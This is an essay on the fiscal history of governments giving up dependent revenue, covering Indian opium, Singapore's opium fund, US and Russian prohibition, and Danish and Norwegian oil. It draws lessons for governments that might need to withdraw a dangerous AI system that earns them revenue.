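The Saudi and Alaskan histories suggest keeping broad taxes even when AI revenue makes them seem unnecessary. A government with a low VAT can raise it within weeks. Even an income tax of 1 or 2 percent would keep employers reporting wages and residents used to filing. To share AI money with voters, a legislature could keep the tax and pay a flat rebate to everyone who files a return. Most people would be as well off as they would be with a repeal, and the state would still have records of their income.

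## Opium revenue in British India and colonial Southeast Asia

For most of the nineteenth century, the British government of India made money by selling opium to China. From the 1870s on, campaigners in Britain pressed it to stop, but exports did not begin to shrink on an agreed schedule until 1908. The government of Singapore, where opium at times supplied more than half of public revenue, took even longer to give up the income. Officials left a detailed record of their reasons for waiting.

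### How the revenue worked

In eastern India the government ran the opium business itself, under a system known as the Bengal monopoly. Only licensed peasants could grow poppies, and they had to sell the harvest to a state agency at a fixed price. Two state factories processed the opium, officials auctioned it in Calcutta, and private merchants shipped it to China. According to *Opium and the British Indian Empire* (Richards 2002), the system hardly changed from the 1790s until the twentieth century.

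In western India, poppies grew in princely states, which Indian rulers governed under British oversight. Private traders bought the opium, known as Malwa opium, and paid the British a pass fee of several hundred rupees per chest before they could ship it from Bombay. The British could charge this fee because they controlled the route to the sea, and since they neither grew nor bought the opium, the fee was almost pure rent. Much of it was also external rent in Beblawi's sense, because Chinese smokers ultimately paid for the opium.

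In the 1880s, India exported an average of more than 90,000 chests of opium a year, enough for 13 million to 14 million daily smokers. Opium brought the government 93.5 million rupees a year, about 16 percent of its revenue and close to the share that South Korea can expect from AI in 2027. According to the historian Rolf Bauer, opium was the second-largest source of revenue for most of the century, after the land tax. Averages over longer periods are lower. Jungkow's essay *Opium in India*, which plays down the trade's importance, puts opium below 9 percent of revenue for 1792–1856 and, using Richards's tables, below 12 percent for 1857–1920.

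Opium's share of government revenue fell after the 1880s. In 1904–05 opium brought in £4.05 million after costs, about £3 million of it from exports to China, according to a parliamentary answer recorded in Hansard (1906). At 15 rupees to the pound, this was about 61 million rupees, equal to roughly a tenth of the government's total revenue in the 1880s, and total revenue had grown since. The comparison slightly exaggerates the fall if the earlier opium figure was before costs.

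### Parliament votes against the trade

China banned opium until Britain and France forced it to legalize imports in the war of 1856–60. In 1874 Quakers in London founded the Society for the Suppression of the Opium Trade. Its allies in the House of Commons proposed abolition in 1875, 1880, 1883, 1886 and 1889, and lost every time.

In April 1891 the House of Commons voted 160 to 130 in favor of a motion that called India's opium revenue "morally indefensible". Robert Fowler then proposed that Britain make up the lost revenue. The Speaker ended the sitting at one in the morning, before the House could vote on Fowler's proposal or take a final vote on the motion. The government of India made no sweeping change.

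In 1893 Parliament again debated who would pay for ending the opium trade. Alfred Webb, a member who opposed the trade, asked for a royal commission, a formal public inquiry, to work out how to replace the revenue. It would look for savings in India's military and civil budgets and decide how much temporary help India needed from the British treasury. Prime Minister William Gladstone accepted a commission but substituted instructions prepared by a junior minister responsible for India. The commission would instead examine whether India should ban opium except for medical use, what a ban would cost, how opium affected Indians and whether Indians would pay for a ban. The House of Commons approved Gladstone's version, which did not mention help from Britain, by 184 votes to 105.

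Neither version of the commission's instructions covered opium's effects on smokers in China, the main customers. Webb's side thought the 1891 vote had already settled that point. The commission therefore had to estimate in detail the economic loss and the budget gap in the withdrawal formula, but not most of the damage that ending exports would prevent. Even an honest inquiry could have reached the wrong answer with these instructions.

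### The Royal Commission, 1893–1895

Two of the nine commissioners, Sir James Lyall and Arthur Fanshawe, were experienced officials of the Indian government who supported the trade. Two others opposed it: the Liberal politician Henry Wilson and Arthur Pease, a member of the Society's governing council. The chairman, Lord Brassey, knew little about India. The rest were a physician, a Conservative politician and two Indians nominated by the viceroy, who headed the British government in India. A provincial governor had recommended one of the Indians, the maharaja of Darbhanga, partly because the maharaja favored keeping the opium revenue. The Society nevertheless praised the commission as fair-minded.

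Before the hearings, Lyall told the viceroy that the facts were already well known. He thought their purpose was to gather enough Indian opinion "to enable the question to be shelved". The commission heard 723 witnesses, 152 of them presented by the Society. The Indian government arranged the tour, supplied the secretary and recruited witnesses, but it refused to look for opponents of the trade.

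Brassey considered replacing the Bengal monopoly with licensed private growers, which would have sharply reduced the revenue. Lyall and the viceroy argued against it, and Brassey gave way. Lyall also pressed the members to agree on their main conclusions in Bombay. Richards suspects that Lyall feared political pressure if they waited until they returned to London.

The Royal Commission on Opium's 1895 report found that opium caused no widespread moral or physical harm in India and that the country's finances could not bear the loss of opium revenue. It concluded that India did not need a ban, and that Indians did not want one or wish to pay for it. Arthur Pease signed the report, and only Henry Wilson dissented.

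John Ellis, a Liberal member of Parliament, accused the Indian government of filtering evidence and withholding witnesses. David Owen, in the standard history of 1934, wrote that the commission had rubber-stamped the existing system. Richards disagrees. He thinks most officials sincerely believed what they told the commission, and he finds its medical conclusions reasonable. Most Indian users ate small, steady doses, and when the commission's physician examined 20 soldiers, he couldn't tell which half took opium. Many Indians also opposed a ban, including most leaders of the Indian National Congress, the young nationalist movement. The *Hindu*, an Indian newspaper in Madras, wrote, "Opium may be a great evil, but national bankruptcy is a greater evil."

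Richards makes a good case that the commission was honest about opium in India, but this doesn't establish that it was reliable on the export trade. The commission's main argument against stopping exports was that Chinese farmers, who were already growing more poppies, would replace the Indian supply. A government that earns money from an AI system could make the same argument about foreign competitors. The argument is sometimes correct, but it makes delaying action seem harmless.

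### The agreement of 1907

On May 30, 1906, the House of Commons again declared the opium trade morally indefensible, this time without a vote. John Morley, the cabinet minister responsible for India, told the viceroy that the motion would have passed by 200 votes. In September the Chinese government ordered the gradual suppression of opium at home and then asked Britain to phase out exports from India.

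According to Luke Gibbon's *Opium, the British Empire and the Beginnings of an International Drugs Control* (2014), officials in India doubted that China was serious about banning opium. China wanted to double its charges on Indian opium, and William Meyer, a senior official, complained that this would move the revenue from India's treasury to China's. He wanted proof that China was enforcing its ban before India cut anything. Edward Baker, who was in charge of India's finances, pointed to Burma, where 13 years of expensive efforts to restrict opium had achieved almost nothing. These were respectable reasons to wait, but the Indian government also had a financial interest in waiting, since it stood to lose £3 million a year.

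The agreement dealt with the uncertainty by starting with a three-year trial. Britain would reduce India's opium exports to China by a tenth each year while China reduced its own production at the same rate. Morley told Parliament that Britain would continue after the three years only if China had kept its side (Hansard, 1907). Each annual cut was 5,100 chests, a tenth of the average that India had sent to China each year in 1901–05. At 1904–05 prices, each cut would reduce annual revenue by about £300,000. The loss was probably smaller at first, because merchants rushed to build up stocks and the price in China reached a record in 1909. India could also offer growers fewer contracts well before each cut.

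In a 1911 agreement, Britain praised China's "pronounced success" in reducing opium production and scheduled the last exports for 1917 (FCDO 1911). Baker and Meyer had been too pessimistic, at least about the first three years.

The agreement did not cover other opium revenue. India exported about 16,000 chests a year to other countries and continued to sell the drug at home. According to figures in Hansard (1924), opium brought in 49 million rupees in 1918–19, after the schedule had run out, twice as much as in 1913–14. Prices had risen during the war, so the real increase was smaller.

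### Why Britain gave way when it did

Britain defended the opium trade at its peak and conceded as it shrank, which roughly fits the view that the trade ended because it had become less profitable. Exports fell from an average of more than 90,000 chests a year in the 1880s to about 67,000 in 1901–05. The economic historians Roy and Gardner add that the profits from opium had gone into other channels by the time governments moved against the trade. But exports fell over about two decades, so the decline cannot explain why the agreement came in 1907 instead of 1900 or 1915.

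Chinese policy better explains the timing, since Britain accepted the plan within a year of the imperial edict, but it doesn't explain why Britain was willing to accept it. When Chinese officials tried to close the trade in the late 1830s, Britain sent warships. But in 1891 a British minister told Parliament that the country would not spend a pound on gunpowder to force opium on China. China could have stopped imports from then on, but it also collected revenue from the drug. In 1892 the statesman Li Hongzhang turned down a proposal from the Society's secretary for both countries to suppress opium together.

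Campaigners had made much the same moral case against opium for more than 30 years, so steady pressure alone cannot explain their sudden success. The change came with the Liberal election victory of 1906, which brought in a sympathetic House of Commons and made Ellis, who had criticized the Royal Commission, Morley's deputy. The Commons passed its resolution almost four months before the Chinese edict, so the campaigners were not simply following China's lead.

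American diplomacy is the weakest explanation for the cuts. The United States initiated the international opium conference in Shanghai, but it met in 1909, after Britain had agreed to the cuts. UNODC's *This day in history the Shanghai Opium Commission 1909* counts the agreement among the reforms that countries made before the conference so they would have progress to report. Morley cited American findings from the Philippines in the 1906 debate, so American evidence may have helped more than diplomacy did.

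Lower revenue probably made the agreement affordable, and the election and the edict then determined its timing. Gibbon adds that Indian officials wanted to protect revenue but also feared unrest if they interfered with a habit that many Indians accepted.

The Indian government lost the money but had little influence over the decision. In 1901 it had persuaded London to stop charging it £12,000 a year for British diplomats in China, arguing that the opium trade gave it no special interest in Chinese diplomacy. Five years later it depended on those diplomats for news of the talks. Morley struck out a sentence suggesting that an Indian expert join the negotiations. British ministers could be firm partly because the loss would fall on India's budget, just as South Korea's budget would suffer if Washington halted new data centers.

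Opium did its harm slowly, and people had argued about it for decades. The Royal Commission alone took 19 months. The case therefore shows how a dependent government can prolong a debate, but it gives little evidence of what such a government would do if it had to decide within days, as in the scenario where investigators have two weeks to judge a dangerous AI system. The one sudden threat to the revenue, the Chinese attempt to close the trade in the late 1830s, led to war, but Britain was protecting its income from another government's decision, not weighing a new danger of its own.

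### Southeast Asia

The Straits Settlements, a British colony made up of Singapore, Penang and Melaka, depended on opium far more than India did. At its nineteenth-century peak, opium supplied over half of the colony's revenue. Asia Experts Forum's *Diana Kim on the Opium Industry in Colonial Southeast Asia* puts the share at over 60 percent of locally collected revenue. In the early 1920s the share was still 55 percent, according to Diana Kim's *The Sticky Problem of Opium Revenue* (2020). Saudi Arabia now gets a similar share of its revenue from oil.

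Until 1909 private businessmen bid at auction for the right to sell opium in the colony, an arrangement known as tax farming. The colony then set up a monopoly with state-owned shops. Kim, in *Empires of Vice* (2020), doubts that such governments turned against opium simply because doctors recognized its dangers or moral crusaders won. She gives more weight to colonial officials, who between the 1890s and the 1940s came to regard the trade, and their own reliance on it, as a problem.

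In 1880 Charles Aitchison, the departing chief commissioner of Burma, then part of British India, wrote that opium smoking was spreading and caused misery and crime. His successor raised the price of opium and cut the number of shops from 68 to 28. In 1893, as the Royal Commission began its hearings in Calcutta, the Indian government published rules banning ethnic Burmans from possessing opium. Berridge (2021), reviewing *Empires of vice*, traces the Burmese monopoly to long disputes among officials over crime and disorder.

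Officials in Singapore worried for years about the government's dependence on opium revenue but did not act. As late as 1903, the governor, Frank Swettenham, admitted that no department had studied how the opium business worked. Many Europeans believed that opium harmed Asians less than other people, which suited a government that depended on opium sales. When Chinese residents protested against the drug in 1906, the official in charge of Chinese affairs suspected that missionaries were behind the protests.

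Kim (2024), in *The "Evil Spectators?"*, describes the merchants, bankers, labor contractors and Chinese mine owners who supported the legal opium trade. All had economic ties to it, though many were ambivalent about the drug.

The search for replacement revenue became another reason to delay ending the opium trade. Officials considered taxes on kerosene, tobacco, alcohol and estates, as well as a state monopoly on pawnbroking. A poll tax on Chinese migrants would have had to be $10 to $15 a head, in local dollars, to raise as much as opium did. The physician Lim Boon Keng objected that the whole colony would benefit from ending the trade, so the Chinese should not pay for it alone. A businessman on the colony's legislative council called an income tax 50 or 100 years ahead of its time and said it would drive away capital and people.

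### The fund to replace opium revenue

At a conference in Geneva in 1924–25, other governments accused Britain of putting money ahead of reform. London pressed the colony to respond, and in August 1925 its financial adviser, Arthur Pountney, proposed the Opium Revenue Replacement Reserve Fund. The colony would invest $30 million from its currency surplus and add a tenth of its revenue each year, and the interest would eventually replace opium revenue.

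If left alone at 4 percent annual interest, $30 million would grow to $36.5 million in five years and then yield $1.46 million a year, the figure Pountney gave. With the annual payments, he expected an income of $2.05 million after five years and $5.9 million after 20. Those figures imply payments of about $2.7 million a year, and so total revenue of about $27 million. If opium supplied 55 percent of that, or $15 million, the fund's income would have replaced only about 40 percent of the opium revenue after 20 years. Pountney's plan could work only if opium sales shrank or the government found other money.

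The fund reached $34 million by the end of its first year. Kim writes that this far exceeded Pountney's projections, but $30 million plus a year's interest and one payment of $2.7 million comes to almost exactly $34 million. After ten years the fund was worth about $62 million, less than the roughly $77 million Pountney's projections implied.

Critics distrusted the fund from the start. Singapore's chamber of commerce complained that Pountney was indulging future generations at the expense of the living. Some officials in London suspected that colonial governments wanted to build up savings and "live like rentiers" on them. Others thought such a large sum would encourage wasteful spending or be diverted to other uses.

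The last worry proved correct. Managers in London invested the money in colonies from Nigeria to Jamaica, and the government used some of it to rescue a loan to a Malayan power company. In 1947 a committee of the Singapore Association estimated that $9 million was missing because the British had used the interest earned during the war instead of reinvesting it. Records of what happened to the fund after the war are incomplete.

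By 1952 the fund held $55 million. Smoking opium in Singapore had become punishable by imprisonment only a year earlier. The government refused a request to spend some of the money on treating addicts. It moved the whole sum into a general reserve in 1953, and by 1959 that reserve had become part of the ordinary budget surplus.

Pountney meant the government to live on the fund's interest, so the fund would have been slow to help if opium were suddenly banned. But the original $30 million equaled about two years of opium revenue. If the colony had been free to spend the capital, it could have closed the opium shops at once and had two years to set up other taxes.

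## Liquor taxes and prohibition in the United States and Russia

Britain cut India's opium exports by a tenth each year, after the trade had already been shrinking for two decades. The United States and Russia gave up liquor revenue much more abruptly, though it had long supplied roughly a third of each government's income. Congress voted for a national ban in 1917, just after enacting an income tax increase that would bring in several times as much as liquor did. The tsar banned vodka in the first weeks of World War I with nothing ready to replace the lost revenue.

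### Liquor taxes before the income tax

Until World War I, the US federal government got most of its revenue from customs duties and excise taxes, which are taxes on particular goods. Congress introduced excise taxes on a large scale to pay for the Civil War and kept those on spirits and tobacco afterward, as Hungerford explains in *U.S. Federal Government Revenues* (2006). By 1910 alcohol brought in more than $200 million a year, over 30 percent of federal revenue, according to a passage from Daniel Okrent's *Last Call* quoted in The Unbroken Window's *Fun Facts to Know and Tell* (2015). That is about twice the share South Korea can expect from AI in 2027.

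Rhode Island repealed its ban on alcohol in 1863 so that it could tax the trade, according to *Adjusting the Lights* (Poelmans and Taylor, 2022). The Anti-Saloon League, one of the main groups behind Prohibition, had trouble winning a national ban because of what it called the "loss of revenue question", according to the American Prohibition Museum. The League could not credibly propose a ban without suggesting another source of revenue. William Jennings Bryan, three times the Democratic candidate for president, supported both the income tax and Prohibition.

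### How the income tax made liquor revenue dispensable

A constitutional amendment allowed a federal income tax in February 1913, and Congress enacted one that October. The basic rate was 1 percent, with higher rates on incomes above $20,000, and only about 2 percent of households paid it. The tax raised too little to replace liquor taxes. The war in Europe then cut trade, and therefore customs revenue, and Congress raised income taxes in 1916 and much more steeply in October 1917.

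Boudreaux and Pritchard, in *The Price of Prohibition* (1994), argue that this increase made national Prohibition possible. They give each year's income-tax receipts and a combined figure for customs and liquor taxes. Subtracting Hungerford's customs figures from the combined figure leaves the liquor taxes.

| Fiscal year, ending in June | Liquor taxes | Income tax |
|---|---|---|
| 1913 | $230 million | $35 million |
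| 1915 | $224 million | $80 million |
| 1916 | $247 million | $125 million |
| 1917 | $284 million | $360 million |
| 1918 | $444 million | $2,314 million |
| 1919 | $483 million | $3,019 million |
| 1920 | $140 million | $3,945 million |

Greenberg gives the same liquor figure for 1915 in *How Has Federal Revenue Changed Over Time*. Hungerford's income-tax figures for 1918 and 1919 differ by several hundred million dollars but show the same pattern.

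Congress sent the Eighteenth Amendment, which banned the manufacture and sale of alcohol, to the states in December 1917. The income tax had raised more than liquor taxes for the first time in the fiscal year that ended that June. Members were relying on a forecast that the tax law they had passed in October would raise $2.5 billion a year. The forecast turned out to be nearly right.

Boudreaux and Pritchard slightly overstate the case when they call the lost liquor revenue trivial in comparison with the income tax. Liquor taxes brought in twice as much in 1919 as in 1915, but their share of the main federal taxes fell from about 36 percent to 11 or 12 percent because total revenue grew much faster. Even after Congress cut taxes in the 1920s, the income tax raised at least $1.6 billion every year until the Depression, more than three times what liquor taxes had raised at their wartime peak.

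### The Depression and repeal

National Prohibition took effect in January 1920 and lasted until December 1933. Boudreaux and Pritchard think the income tax also explains why it ended. Income-tax receipts fell from $2.4 billion in 1930 to $747 million in 1933, a drop of 69 percent, or 60 percent after adjusting for deflation. In 1932, Congress tried to fill the gap by raising income-tax rates and adding new excise taxes. The lowest income-tax rate rose from 1⅛ to 4 percent, but receipts kept falling because incomes were collapsing.

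Supporters of repeal began to emphasize the revenue it would raise. Jouett Shouse, president of the Association Against the Prohibition Amendment, predicted at least $1 billion in additional taxes. The Democratic platform of 1932 promised "a proper and needed revenue". Boudreaux and Pritchard apply that phrase to repeal as a whole, but in the text that Poelmans, Dove and Taylor (2017) quote in *The politics of beer*, it applies to the legalization of beer.

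In February 1933 Congress proposed the Twenty-first Amendment to repeal Prohibition. In March, nine days after taking office, President Franklin Roosevelt asked Congress to legalize weak beer in the meantime. Congress did so within days and taxed it at $5 a barrel, or about a penny on a ten-cent glass. Estimates of the yield ranged from $125 million to $375 million a year, or one-sixth to one-half of that year's income-tax receipts. Congress had kept federal alcohol taxes in law throughout Prohibition, so the government could collect them as soon as legal sales resumed.

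Liquor taxes rose from 2 percent of federal revenue in 1933 to 9 percent in 1934 and 13 percent in 1936. They stayed well below Shouse's billion dollars and never regained their prewar share. Some supporters of repeal also hoped that drinkers would take over part of the income-tax burden. Union workers earning $2,000 to $3,000 got a small cut in their effective rate, from 2 percent to 1.6 percent, but wealthy backers such as the du Pont family did not get the lower rates they wanted.

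The best evidence for the fiscal explanation is a 1934 admission by one of the House leaders of the repeal campaign that repeal would have taken at least ten more years without the argument about revenue. He may have exaggerated the importance of an argument he had used himself, but he was in a good position to know which arguments changed votes.

### Other explanations of Prohibition and repeal

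The income tax can explain why Congress felt able to ban alcohol, but the demand for a ban came from a large and patient movement. The Anti-Saloon League campaigned for bans first in towns, then in counties, states and finally the whole country. In 1906 only three states had statewide bans. Another 26 adopted them between 1914 and 1918, and by 1919, 33 states had them, three fewer than the number needed to ratify a constitutional amendment.

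A purely fiscal explanation does not fit these state bans well. The federal income tax did not replace the liquor taxes and license fees that states and towns gave up, yet most states banned alcohol on their own and only Connecticut and Rhode Island failed to ratify the Eighteenth Amendment. In *Factors influencing the timing and type of state-level alcohol prohibitions*, Poelmans, Dove and colleagues (2022) studied 70 years of state laws and found that jobs in breweries and distilleries, the strength of particular churches and bans in neighboring states helped explain which states prohibited alcohol.

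A more direct test would be whether states that depended heavily on their own liquor taxes were less willing to vote for a ban. No published study seems to have isolated that effect. Munger and Schaller (1997), in *The Prohibition-Repeal Amendments*, come closest by analyzing how the states voted on both amendments. They conclude that citizens' preferences did not change wholesale between 1919 and 1933. In their account, liquor producers failed to mobilize effectively in 1919, and by 1933 the moral and economic arguments that had together won Prohibition were no longer aligned. Lost tax revenue could have been one of the economic arguments that came to favor repeal.

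The effect of wartime feeling on prohibition is harder to separate from that of tax revenue, because the war produced both the tax increase and a campaign to save grain for soldiers. The Russian case helps a little. The tsar banned vodka when Russia had no working income tax, which shows that prohibition did not always require replacement revenue.

Many historians attribute repeal to failed enforcement. Alcohol consumption during Prohibition was, by one estimate, 50 to 70 percent of its earlier level. García-Jimeno (2011) uses data on American cities to argue that people turned against the law because they became more pessimistic about the cost of enforcing it. Boudreaux and Pritchard reply that Congress could simply have stopped paying for enforcement, as states have done with old laws against adultery. That would have satisfied drinkers, but the government still could not have openly taxed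 a trade that the Constitution prohibited.

The dates support parts of both accounts. New York repealed its Prohibition enforcement law in 1923, and Wisconsin's voters repealed theirs by two to one in April 1929, six months before the stock-market crash. Dissatisfaction with Prohibition therefore came before the revenue shortage. But the movement for national repeal gained momentum only after receipts fell, so the shortage probably brought forward a change that many voters already wanted.

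City voters and party politics also affected liquor policy. In Rhode Island in the 1850s, the dry towns were mostly rural, while Providence and Newport allowed alcohol. *Constitutional Choices* (2018) argues that both national parties were divided over alcohol, and that Congress passed the Eighteenth Amendment without either party's official support. In 1933 the House passed the beer bill by 316 votes to 97. Poelmans, Dove and Taylor found that Democrats and members from brewing states were more likely to support it. A state's economic need, its vote for Roosevelt and its share of Catholics did not reliably raise support. These findings do not rule out a revenue motive, because every member faced the same federal shortfall and comparing members from different states cannot measure its effect.

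### Russia gives up vodka

Russian rulers had profited from vodka since the first state taverns opened, and a 1649 law made it illegal to buy or sell vodka outside them, according to *Drinking . . . We Cannot Do without It* (2006). By the early twentieth century, alcohol supplied about a third of state revenue. Marks (2014), in *War Finance (Russian Empire)*, puts vodka's share at 28 percent of the budget on the eve of World War I, more than any other source.

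In August 1914 Tsar Nicholas II banned vodka sales while the army mobilized, then extended the ban for the rest of the war. In late September he wrote in a telegram that he had decided to end the government's sale of vodka "forever", Time reports. He and his advisers believed that drunkenness had contributed to Russia's defeat by Japan in 1905 and to the revolution of that year.

Russia's wartime prohibition is a clear counterexample to the idea that governments never give up revenue they depend on. The tsar acted within weeks of the war's start. He believed that drink threatened the army and his own rule, and he did not need a parliamentary majority. He also underestimated the cost, because his government, like the others, expected a short war. A year later Andrei Shingarev, a liberal member of the Duma, the Russian parliament, complained that no country at war had ever "renounced the principal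 source of its revenue".

Russia then tried most of the usual substitutes:

- **Taxes.** The government raised existing taxes and railroad charges, but taxes paid for less of the war than loans or new money did. Sugar, tobacco, matches, spirits and oil had supplied four-fifths of tax revenue before 1914, so poorer Russians already carried much of the burden. The finance minister, Petr Bark, prepared an income tax in 1915. Both the liberal leader and the far right in the Duma supported an income tax, but landowners and companies fought it. It came into force on January 1, 1917, more than two years after the vodka ban.
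- **Loans.** Russia borrowed more than 8 billion rubles abroad, and Britain demanded gold as security. The government also sold 8 billion rubles of war bonds at home, but the State Bank lent many of the buyers the money.
- **Printing money.** The State Bank printed 4 million to 5 million rubles a day before the war and 50 million a day by early 1917. New money covered 31 percent of the cost of the war.

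Prices doubled between 1914 and 1916. By February 1917 a ruble bought 30 percent of what it had bought before the war. Peasants held back grain because the government capped its price, and they also distilled it into moonshine, which worsened food shortages in the cities, according to *Alcohol Monopoly*. Food riots in the capital contributed to the tsar's abdication.

The vodka ban contributed to this collapse, but the war was the main cause. Marks puts the budget deficit at 76 percent in 1915. If that is a share of spending, revenue covered 24 percent. Had vodka still supplied 28 percent of all revenue, revenue would have covered about 33 percent of spending (24 ÷ 0.72), leaving a deficit of 67 percent. Germany and Britain ran deficits of about the same size, but they had much larger bond markets, while Russia had to print more of the money to cover its deficit. Russia also lost a fifth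 of its factory output to German occupation, and its exports had fallen by 75 percent by 1915.

The Bolsheviks, who took power in October 1917, kept prohibition until 1924. They restored a full state monopoly on vodka in August 1925, largely to raise revenue.

### Gorbachev's campaign

By 1979 the Soviet government was collecting 25.4 billion rubles in indirect taxes on alcohol, more than it raised from income tax, according to von Geldern's *Gorbachev's Anti-Alcohol Campaign*. Mikhail Gorbachev began a campaign against drinking in May 1985, shortly after he became Soviet leader. He cut production, raised prices and shortened liquor store hours, but did not ban alcohol. The CIA's *Gorbachev's Campaign Against Alcohol* (1986) called the effort serious and determined.

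Legal consumption fell to its lowest point, 3.9 liters of pure alcohol per person, in 1987, according to the US National Academies. Illegal distilling made up for part of the drop. Even so, death rates and drink-related accidents fell, and newborns were healthier, according to The Moscow Times' *30 Years On, Gorbachev Rues Running of His Soviet Anti-Alcohol Campaign*.

Estimates of the cost to the state vary widely. The newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda put the loss at 20 billion rubles. A 1993 study by Tarschys, cited in *1980s Propaganda*, estimated 37 billion over three years. That would be about 12 billion a year, nearly half of what alcohol taxes raised in 1979.

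In the summer of 1986, Gorbachev said that the anti-alcohol campaign was worth the lost revenue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Prices Again Hiked in Soviet Liquor Crackdown*. But the government began to reverse course in 1988. The National Academies attribute the retreat to lost tax revenue and the unpopularity of the restrictions, without settling which mattered more. A 1988 CIA report describes wider budget trouble, with state spending surging, revenue falling short, and the government creating money to cover the deficit. Gorbachev said in 2015 that he should have moved gradually, which might have given the treasury time to find other revenue.

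### Replacement revenue and the pressure to reverse a ban

The American and Russian bans had such different results partly because the United States could replace its liquor revenue more easily. It could do so several times over, so the unfilled gap in the withdrawal formula was zero. Russia could replace only part of its liquor revenue, and much of that with newly printed money. But the United States was also richer and fought its war overseas, so comparing the two countries cannot isolate the effect of the income tax.

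The American government had built up the income tax to pay for the war, not to ban alcohol, and the opponents of drink benefited. A government that wanted to be able to withdraw a dangerous AI system could not count on a similar coincidence. The Russian income tax, which took more than two years to arrive, is a better guide to how long a new tax can take when a government starts preparing only after losing the revenue.

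The United States, the Soviet Union in 1925 and Gorbachev's government all went back to relying on liquor revenue, at least partly because they wanted the money. Fiscal dependence may therefore do more to shorten a ban than to prevent one. Suppose a government switches off a faulty AI system that brought in $25 billion a year and covers the loss with higher income taxes. If a recession later cuts income-tax receipts by $25 billion, switching the system back on would look like an easy way to close the gap, even if engineers had not yet fixed the fault. Legislators would also find it easier to promise that revenue than to defend the ban, because the ban would have kept anyone from seeing the danger.

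## Oil-producing governments and the phase-out of fossil fuels

At the UN climate summit in Dubai in 2023, nearly 200 countries agreed to transition away from fossil fuels, including some whose governments rely largely on oil or gas revenue. The transition is an ongoing test of whether fiscal dependence makes governments slow to give up harmful revenue. If it does, the governments that earn the most from fossil fuels should resist a phase-out most. Broadly they do, and the governments that have promised a phase-out had little to lose. But Norway could afford to stop exploring and hasn't, while New Zealand banned new offshore exploration and later reversed the ban, although it earned very little from oil.

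### Carbon entanglement

The OECD uses the term "carbon entanglement" for governments' reliance on fossil-fuel revenues, such as oil royalties, as a key part of their tax base, and regards it as an important political obstacle to deep cuts in emissions. A 2013 speech, *What Dealing with Climate Change Means for Government Policies*, credits the term to Ángel Gurría, then head of the OECD, and puts member governments' income from oil and gas extraction at about $200 billion a year. That was probably a little over 1 percent of their total revenue, so the typical rich country depends little on this income. By contrast, *The fiscal implications of the low carbon transition* reports that half of the countries classed as resource-rich got at least 50 percent of their government revenue from fossil fuels.

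Countries without oil can also depend on fossil fuel revenue, because many of them tax motor fuel. If drivers buy 10 billion liters a year and pay 50 cents of tax on each, the treasury collects $5 billion. It loses half of that if half the drivers switch to electric cars. A tax on AI use would create the same problem, since it would discourage use while giving the treasury a reason to want more of it.

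Governments also spend heavily on fossil fuels, so revenue cannot be their only reason for protecting them. The OECD cites estimates that support for fossil-fuel production and consumption in 76 economies totalled between $373 billion and $617 billion a year from 2010 to 2015, much of which kept fuel cheap for voters.

Studying individual countries is more informative than a statistical test comparing governments' dependence on oil revenue with the limits they have set on production. Hardly any large producer has set a limit, which leaves little variation to explain. The governments with the most oil revenue also tend to have the most oil workers and the most powerful oil companies, so the effect of revenue would be hard to isolate.

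### What Denmark gave up

In December 2020 a broad majority in the Danish Parliament canceled the country's eighth round of oil and gas licensing and all future rounds, and set 2050 as the end date for production. Denmark was the largest oil producer in the European Union. According to the Danish Ministry of Climate, Energy and Utilities' *Denmark introduces cutoff date of 2050 for oil and gas extraction* (2020), every other country with an end date produced significantly less.

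Even so, Denmark gave up very little. The North Sea brought the state 5.9 billion kroner in 2019, about half a percent of public revenue. It had brought in 541 billion since 1972, an average of more than 11 billion a year. The energy ministry estimated that the decision would cost 13 billion kroner, about $2.1 billion, though SBS's *Denmark will end oil and gas exploration in the North Sea* notes that the figure was very uncertain. Spread over 30 years, the loss comes to about 430 million kroner a year, less than 0.05 percent of public revenue.

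Existing operators kept their terms and did not have to close any wells. The industry employed only about 4,000 people, directly or indirectly, and the Danish government promised €27 million in support for the affected area, according to the IEA's *Denmark’s oil and gas exploration ban*. Interest in new licenses was also fading, as the French company Total had withdrawn from the eighth round that October, leaving a single applicant. As with Indian opium, the trade had begun to shrink before the government gave it up.

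World Oil's *EU’s biggest oil producer to end North Sea operations by 2050* (2020) reported that the minister responsible, Dan Jørgensen, hoped other countries would conclude "if Denmark can do it, so can we". That is a reasonable hope for countries with budgets like Denmark's, but a government that gets 60 percent of its revenue from oil learns almost nothing from the Danish decision about how it would cope with a phase-out.

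### Denmark reconsiders

Denmark's existing licenses run until 2042, and the company, now called TotalEnergies, wants to extend them to 2050. That would respect the end date set in 2020 but allow eight more years of production. In opposition, Samira Nawa had called an extension "completely unacceptable". As climate minister in July 2026, she left the question open, according to B.T.'s *"Den grønneste regering" er åben for mere gas fra Nordsøen* (2026).

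The Danish government is still waiting for its own analysis of longer oil and gas licences, and existing estimates of the extra public revenue differ widely. Nordsøfonden, a state-owned North Sea fund, estimates 26 billion to 48 billion kroner, and TotalEnergies estimates 30 billion to 50 billion, the newspaper B.T. reports in *Nordsøfonden ser milliardgevinst ved længere olie- og gaslicenser* (2026). The green think tank Concito thinks 3 billion is closer, though it does not call that an exact figure. In B.T.'s *Tænketank sår tvivl om Nordsøfondens milliardprovenu fra forlænget oliejagt* (2026), Concito's economist objects that the fund assumes high prices and new fields that oil companies may never develop. The fund replies that it used a middle scenario from the International Energy Agency.

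The ministry expects nearly 6 million tons of extra greenhouse gases between 2042 and 2050, while TotalEnergies expects 1.4 million or 2.1 million, partly because it assumes that one field closes in 2040. The company also counts on efficiency measures that it is not required to carry out.

Nawa has said that the state might lose money, because it would have to pay for emission cuts elsewhere to make up for the extra gas. If those cuts cost 750 kroner a ton, offsetting 6 million tons would cost 4.5 billion kroner. The state would then lose 1.5 billion on Concito's revenue estimate and gain 21.5 billion on the fund's lowest estimate. The decision therefore depends almost entirely on which forecast is used.

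The company that wants the extension estimates the highest revenue and the lowest emissions, while the green think tank estimates the lowest revenue. The forecasters may all be honest, but a minister who wanted the money could still choose a respectable forecast that justified taking it, much as officials could choose among three teams' estimates of an AI system's danger. Even 48 billion kroner over eight years would be only about half a percent of public revenue at its 2019 level. Several right-leaning parties still complain that the treasury could miss out on billions, so revenue can become part of the debate long before a budget depends on it.

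### Norway keeps exploring

Norway gets about 30 percent of its revenue from oil, according to Drago and Laine, and offers companies new exploration areas every year. In December 2020, the same month as Denmark's decision, Norway's Supreme Court upheld Arctic drilling licenses that environmental groups had challenged.

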